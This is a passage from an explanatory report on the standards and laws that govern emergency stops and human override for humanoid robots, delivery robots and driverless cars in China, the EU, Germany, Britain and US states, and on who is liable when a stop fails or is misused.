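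ISO 4448 is the only series in the table devoted to robots on pavements and in other public areas. It treats such a robot as a participant in traffic as well as a machine, so its planned parts cover topics such as how robots share a footpath with pedestrians. The published overview describes the field and sets no stopping distance. For now, a city that wants every delivery robot to stop within 1 m has to write that figure into its own permit.

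UL 4600, which is written for vehicles that need no human supervision while they drive, requires the developer to present a safety case rather than prescribing a button, a braking rate or a response time. It lists many topics that the case has to address, including faults and encounters with pedestrians and other road users. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise dragging, was its principal author.

This method can deal with the conflict between stopping and getting out of the way. A developer can argue for a hard stop after a collision and a pull-over after a sensor fault, and an assessor can look for cases in which the car would respond the wrong way. But two developers can reach different answers. One car might have a stop button for passengers and another only a call button, so a firefighter who learns how to stop the first may not know how to stop the second.

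Some drone standards cover operation and others cover equipment. ISO 21384-3 covers operating procedures, so it deals more with the operator's emergency plans than with how the drone's electronics carry them out. ASTM F3322 is an American specification for parachutes on small drones. The motors have to stop when the parachute opens, or the propellers could cut or tangle its lines. An operator who flies over a street festival may need both documents, because a good parachute does not help if the emergency plan has the pilot fly the drone back over the crowd.

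### China's standards for humanoids

China has moved faster than most countries to write standards specifically for humanoids. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover several subjects, including safety, capability tests, technical interfaces and applications. China had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July.

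China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. In *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), Beijing Daily interviewed E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control. That part recommends a top speed of 0.5 m/s when a robot is close to people. It also requires robots to update the data on their joints and posture at least 200 times a second and calculate their whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. The article doesn't mention an emergency stop requirement.

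The speed recommendation helps when a robot is walking towards somebody. In the 1.7 seconds allowed earlier for the person, the signal and the machine to react, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers 0.85 m, half as far as one walking at 1 m/s. If it then takes another second to stop, it covers about 1.1 m in total. But a limit on walking speed does not limit how fast a leg can swing, so it would not have prevented the kicks in Xiangyang and Urumqi.

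The computing limits do little to shorten a stop. Together with the recommended 1-millisecond joint control cycle, they total about 26 milliseconds, while the mechanical stop in the Siemens cell takes 0.3 to 1 second. The limits also help the robot keep its balance while it brakes, which may matter more than the time they save.

On 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed nine more standards, this time mandatory ones. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start writing them. Their subjects include electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data recording and ethical design, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026).

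The "off switch" in that headline is a one-touch control that the ethics standard would require for ending the robot's emotional mode, in which it simulates feelings or companionship. The robot could keep walking after someone pressed it. The other provisions that Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) describes cover matters such as privacy, consent to intimate contact and a permanent identification code, and none of them is a physical emergency stop.

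A stop requirement would fit better in the proposed standard on mechanical safety. The proposed standard on data recording could also help if it required robots to store each command, each stop and the time between them. Stan reports that the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their robots can do, but manufacturers also benefit from requirements that their current models already meet. Outside engineers should therefore have a say in any stop requirement.

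The clearest Chinese wording on human override is in the ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots, which the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 30 November. They call for manual intervention and transfer of control so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). This covers more than an emergency stop, since "adjust" could mean sending the robot somewhere else. As reported, the guidelines do not specify who must be able to intervene or how quickly, so a phone app that takes ten seconds to open could satisfy the wording.

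### Why certification is often voluntary

A company has to follow a standard only if a law, a permit or a contract requires it. ISO writes standards but does not certify products. A manufacturer can declare that its robot meets a standard or pay an independent testing body to check.

There is a reasonable case for leaving some of these standards voluntary. Committees take years to write them, and a strict rule written for wheeled machines could force a humanoid to cut its power and fall. Certification is also expensive for a company that changes its hardware every few months, because a new leg or balancing program can invalidate earlier tests.

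A company that skips the safety tests can sell its robot sooner and more cheaply, and spectators cannot tell that it was not tested. The people at risk did not buy the robot or sign a contract, so they cannot insist on a certificate, but a shopping centre, museum or insurer can.

A venue that asks for a certificate should check what the certificate covers. A testing body may have certified the emergency stop button, the safety controller or the complete robot. It may have tested the robot with different software from the version the venue will use, or under an industrial standard that doesn't cover robots used around the public.

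### The Figure AI complaint

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, alleges in a California lawsuit that the company gave up certifying its humanoid robot's emergency stop. Figure AI develops humanoids for workplaces and, eventually, for homes. Gruendel sued on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The company had dismissed him on 2 September, and he alleges that his safety warnings were the reason.

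Accounts of Gruendel's complaint differ slightly on the emergency stop. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he pressed for an emergency stop button to protect employees working near the robots, and the company first cooperated but then largely abandoned the effort. The law firm DDG writes in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that he recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and warned about the end of certification work. A blog post, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), lists the certification among the safety measures that the company allegedly removed or downgraded.

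These versions are compatible, because a robot can have a working stop button that nobody outside the company has certified. The allegation therefore does not mean that Figure's robots had no means of stopping. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court.

The complaint also alleges that a robot moved at superhuman speed in an impact test and produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. It describes another incident in which a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. If those descriptions are accurate, a certified stop button would have done little to prevent the first punch, and the same is true of the kicks in China. Gruendel also urged the company to move staff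 away from the robots.

The court may never decide whether Figure's emergency stop was adequate, because Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. One of the California laws he relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so he could win even if the robots were safer than he thought. Figure could win despite an inadequate stop if it showed that it dismissed him for other reasons.

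## What the law requires

The most detailed European rules on stopping a machine are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale.

The regulation excludes motor vehicles that need road approval, aircraft to the extent that aviation law covers the same risks, and machines built for the police or the military. It therefore doesn't cover driverless cars, but it usually covers delivery robots. European approval rules for motor vehicles start at a design speed of 25 km/h, and those for smaller vehicles such as quadricycles exclude anything without a seat, so a robot that carries only parcels at walking pace counts as machinery.

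Research machines are exempt only if they are for temporary use in laboratories, so remote-controlled rubbish bins on a public plaza would not qualify. At trade fairs and demonstrations, a company may show a machine that doesn't comply, provided that a visible sign marks it as non-compliant and the organisers take adequate measures to protect people. A humanoid prototype could therefore dance at a European trade fair, but the organisers would need protective measures, such as a barrier, as well as the sign.

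### The emergency stop duty

Among the safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation, section 1.2.4.3 requires one or more emergency stop devices that people can see, recognise and reach quickly. The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. As under ISO 13850, the stop stays in force until someone releases it, and the device may supplement other safeguards but not replace them.

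A machine needs no emergency stop if the device would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. Portable hand-held and hand-guided machines are also exempt. The first exception concerns the machine's stopping time, not the time a person needs to find a control. A manufacturer could argue that an emergency stop button would add nothing because its robot's ordinary stop already brakes as hard as possible. That may be true for an employee holding the remote control, but the button would still help a stranger who has no remote.

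A humanoid manufacturer could hardly use the exception, because an emergency stop does shorten a long spell of uncontrolled movement, even though it does nothing against a kick that lasts half a second. The danger of a fall doesn't remove the duty either, because the regulation requires a stop that creates no additional risks. In practice, the robot has to sit down or stand still under control. If it stays standing with its power on, section 1.2.4.2 requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stop. Under section 1.2.6, a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and it is hard to see how a robot that falls over when its battery dies could comply.

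Under section 1.2.1, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The company that rented out the humanoid in Linyi said the robot could not promptly interrupt its routine. In Europe, such a robot would probably violate this rule unless it had a separate working stop.

### A delivery robot under the Machinery Regulation

Section 1.2.4 contains the duty to fit an emergency stop, but under section 3.3.3 it "does not apply to the travelling function." A pavement robot whose only dangerous movement is driving can therefore comply without an emergency stop button.

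An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles near it, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A delivery robot on a pavement can't work in an enclosed zone, so it has to detect people.

| Section of Annex III | What it means for a pavement robot |
|---|---|
| 3.3.3, detection | It needs sensors that find people in time |
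| 3.3.3, braking | It has to stop and stay put with every load and on every slope the manufacturer allows |
| 1.2.1 and 1.2.6, stop command | It still stops if the network fails just after the command arrives |
| 3.2.4, supervisory function | A supervisor can stop it, start it or send it to a safe place |
| 3.3, safety functions | Its sensors keep protecting people while it follows the supervisor's orders |
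| 1.2.4.3, emergency stop | It needs one for a powered lid or an arm, but not for driving |

The regulation sets no detection distance. By the earlier calculation, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s has to detect an approaching adult at least 2.4 m away and a running child about 3.7 m away. A manufacturer that plans only for adults would have trouble defending its risk assessment, since children on a pavement are foreseeable.

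What counts as travelling is less clear for humanoids. Walking across a shopping centre counts and waving an arm does not, but a martial-arts routine in which the robot steps forward and kicks combines the two kinds of movement. The safest reading is that the emergency stop duty covers such a routine.

Leaving out an emergency stop button is defensible for a large autonomous machine in a quarry, where no one should be close enough to press it. On a pavement, a person whose foot is under a wheel needs a stop control but has no legal right to one. The manufacturer may still fit a button because of its risk assessment, and a future standard could require one.

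### What the supervisor may do

Section 3.2.4 limits the supervisory function to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and surroundings, and an alert when something dangerous happens or is about to. The regulation does not require the supervisor to watch the machine constantly.

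The section also allows the supervisor's commands only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this applies to the stop command as well as the start command, so a supervisor who needs to stop the robot because the camera picture has frozen could find the stop button disabled. A sensible designer would make the robot stop by itself when the picture fails and keep the supervisor's stop command available throughout. But a robot that loses its connection on a crossing should clear the road before it halts, and the regulation does not specify whether clearing the road or stopping takes priority.

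Steering the robot around roadworks goes beyond these three permitted actions. An employee who does it is a driver, because the regulation's definition includes people who guide a machine by remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a set time. The last condition legally requires a watchdog, but the regulation lets the manufacturer set the time limit.

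A robot that uses machine learning to recognise people may also need an outside assessment. The regulation requires safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, and manufacturers have an interest in arguing that it does not.

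### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build this in. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign the people who oversee it. The article does not give bystanders a way to stop the system. Perez points out that no public authority may operate the stop either, and that the act does not define a safe state.

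The article now matters much less for machines that move among people than its wording suggests. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of the act that already covered motor vehicles and civil aviation, where only a few articles apply and Article 14 does not. A security robot that identifies faces could still fall under the act because of that use, but its stop button would have to interrupt the identification, not necessarily stop the wheels.

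Machinery law is supposed to restore the protection. The amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the European Commission to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

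It makes sense to apply one set of rules to each machine, especially as the two laws overlap. But the change leaves a gap of about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, when a delivery robot has to meet neither Article 14 nor its replacement. The Commission could use that time to clarify what the AI Act left vague, such as whether a pavement robot that has stopped in the road is in a safe state.

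### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have rules of their own, and these differ a good deal between countries.

| Rules | Remote supervision | Minimal risk condition | Emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Training and qualifications for remote staff | The car has to reach one after a failure | Answer within 30 seconds, access to overrides, orders to leave an area |
| Germany | A technical supervisor can switch off autonomous driving at any time | A halt in the safest possible place with hazard lights on | The supervisor has to start measures to secure the traffic |
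| Great Britain | A licensed operator answers for trips without a responsible person on board | Left to detailed rules and individual approvals | Police powers to stop and seize vehicles |
| China | At most three driverless taxis per remote safety operator | In Shenzhen, hazard lights and a halt out of the way, or slowing or a remote takeover | Mostly a matter for city rules |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | None, since a driver is on board | A controlled halt if the driver does not respond | No special access |

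Germany's road traffic act, amended in 2021, describes the stop most completely. A human "technical supervisor" can deactivate autonomous driving at any time, and the car must then put itself into a minimal risk condition. It must also do so if its radio link breaks or somebody tampers with it. The supervisor can suggest a manoeuvre, but the car must refuse one that would endanger people. Control centres need this distinction between an order to stop, which is binding, and other instructions, which are closer to advice.

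China is the only one of these countries with a simple national limit on the number of cars per remote operator. Under the transport ministry's 2023 guidelines, fully driverless taxis in approved areas may use remote safety operators if there is at least one for every three cars. Waymo has about one assistant for every 43 cars, but the ratios are not directly comparable because its assistants mostly give advice. If each car needs help 3% of the time, as in the earlier example, an operator who is helping one of three cars has about a 6% chance that another will need help at the same moment. With 20 cars per operator, the chance is about 44%. The limit would have helped less in Wuhan, where more than 100 cars stopped together.

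Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the framework, but the government does not plan to put it fully into effect until the second half of 2027. For trips without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems. The detailed rules govern how fast it must respond.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver is ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, and it should brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 m while waiting and another 160 m while braking. That is reasonable for the expected end of a motorway section. After a severe fault, the car may begin stopping immediately. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation, based on a safety case, for automated driving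 in general and sent it for a vote scheduled for June.

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles require a way for passengers to ask the car to stop through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is gentler than an emergency stop and better suited to traffic. The rules also require a way out of the stationary vehicle, which some of the passengers in Wuhan could not find.

### California's rules for emergency crews

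California has the most specific rules on access for police and firefighters, largely because of incidents involving them in San Francisco. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, every driverless car needs a two-way voice link to a remote operator who knows the car's situation. Emergency officials must be able to reach the operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

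The 30-second limit applies to answering, not to stopping the car. A car at 48 km/h travels 400 m in that time, so the rule cannot prevent an imminent collision. It is useful once the car has stopped and a crew has to work beside it.

Officials can also order autonomous cars out of an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company has two minutes after receiving an electronic order to direct its cars to leave the zone and keep others out. The limit covers only sending the instruction, so a car stuck in gridlock or floodwater may take much longer to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*.

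The state's motor vehicle department also requires companies to give crews access to manual override systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* describes a bill that would go further by requiring an emergency steering wheel in every commercial driverless vehicle, for use by firefighters, tow operators and other trained people. This would help most with cars designed without a steering wheel. Car thieves could also use the wheel, so it would need a lock that a firefighter can open even at night in the rain.

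When a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, the police can send its company a notice of noncompliance. Planetizen's *California Governor Vetoes Autonomous Truck Ban, Approves New Guidelines for AVs* (2024) reports that these notices carry no fine, but that a company could lose its permit if it receives enough of them. Few officials want to impose that penalty over a blocked fire engine, because it shuts down the whole service. The 2026 rules add milder measures, such as limits on the number of cars, their speed, or the areas and weather in which they may drive.

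### Pavement robots in Pennsylvania and San Francisco

Pennsylvania legalised delivery robots in 2020 and treats them as pedestrians. They may weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo and drive at up to 12 mph (19 km/h) in pedestrian areas. The law requires brakes that can bring the robot to a controlled stop, a marking with the owner's contact details, and insurance. It does not require a stop button or specify a stopping distance.

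With the braking and delays assumed in the earlier calculations, a pavement robot travelling at 12 mph needs about 8 m to stop if its sensors react and 16 m if a person has to. The Avride robot that bumped into a woman in Philadelphia was probably going far slower than the law allows. A legal speed limit well above the speeds cautious companies use protects pedestrians only from the most careless operators.

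San Francisco's ordinance of December 2017 allowed only tests, with at most three robots per company and nine in the whole city, at no more than 3 mph (4.8 km/h). A human operator had to stay within 30 feet (9 m). At 3 mph, a robot travels about 2.7 m during a human-triggered stop. An operator 9 m away can stop it within that distance by using a remote control, but not by walking to a button on the robot.

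San Francisco requires a person who can see the scene to stay next to every robot, which is close to ideal for safety but too expensive for a delivery business. Pennsylvania's rule makes the business possible and leaves stopping the robot to the company. A city could take a middle course by requiring a public stop button and a tested stopping distance. Both cost far less than having an employee walk alongside.

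### Forty instruments on AI, seven with a binding stop

Laws written for AI in general add little. Perez examined forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies, including technical standards and AI companies' policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of the seven require stopping an AI system while it is running. The others mostly require suspending a service or its use.

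The survey leaves out vehicle codes and the Machinery Regulation, so it does not count Germany's rules on technical supervisors or the European rules for delivery robots, although both are stricter about stopping than most of the rules it does count. For physical machines, "seven of forty" therefore understates how much the law requires. The gaps that Perez finds in the seven are more informative, and some of them also appear in the laws on machines.

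**Who may stop the system.** In Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, since no particular agency has to prepare for it. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must act, suspending the system if necessary, and the authorities can also order a suspension. None of these laws gives pedestrians the power to stop a system.

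Under the AI Act, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The provider writes those instructions, and the deployer often has no independent way to judge the danger. A bystander's observations carry hardly any weight, although the bystander may be the only witness to a collision.

Perez finds no instrument that settles who may authorise a machine's return to service after a stop, or what they must check first. Machinery law partly addresses this by requiring that releasing an emergency stop not restart the machine. But the Machinery Regulation lets automatic machines restart on their own after other kinds of stop if this creates no hazard. California has a better answer for emergency zones. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the emergency official decides how long autonomous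 cars must stay away and can extend the time.

A similar rule would suit a robot that has hurt someone. The company could reset it only after an employee had checked the scene and saved the recordings. After a serious injury, the company would also need the consent of the police or a safety authority.

### Who is liable when a stop fails

European product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. If a robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence. Such a rule could have helped the family in Xiangyang, who asked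 for the robot's logs but did not get them.

The Machinery Regulation's exemption for travel can make it harder for an injured pedestrian to prove a claim. If a delivery robot's sensors fall short of section 3.3.3, the pedestrian can rely on the presumption, but if the robot merely lacks a stop button, there may be no broken rule, and the pedestrian has to show in another way that the design was unsafe. Still, meeting the minimum requirements does not fully protect the manufacturer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until official standards for the regulation appear, manufacturers should follow the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

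Several countries let victims of accidents involving self-driving cars claim compensation without first finding out which part failed. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in autonomous driving, twice the usual limit. In Great Britain, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In Shenzhen, when a driverless car is at fault, its owner or manager pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. These rules help when a car fails to stop, because a pedestrian cannot know whether the brakes, the network or the supervisor was too slow.

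In the United States, the outcome depends more on the individual case. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, who had failed to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had blamed the company's poor supervision as well, but only the operator, who was expected to stop the car, was prosecuted. If courts follow that pattern, companies have a reason to keep a human "in charge" who cannot realistically intervene.

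In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. A Tesla with its driver assistance switched on ran through a junction and killed a young woman while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, which was ordered to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. Damages of that size give manufacturers a strong motive to build safeguards that don't depend on an attentive driver.

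### Who is liable when someone misuses a stop

A person who presses a stop button as a joke can be liable for any resulting injuries under the ordinary rules on negligence or intentional harm. In Germany, someone who stops a driverless car in moving traffic for fun might also commit the crime of dangerous interference with road traffic if anyone is nearly hurt. The practical difficulty is finding the culprit, as in the Maryland escalator case.

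An honest mistake is usually judged by whether a reasonable person could have seen a danger in that moment. Someone who stops a robot because a child is lying beside it should pass that test easily. German law also covers people who have no stop button and use force. Section 228 of the civil code lets a person damage another's property to avert a danger that comes from it, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. That would normally cover tipping over a delivery robot that is pushing against someone's legs, but it would not cover kicking the robot a minute later out of anger.

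Few pedestrians know about section 228, and fewer will think of it in an emergency, so a notice on the robot would reassure them more than the law does.
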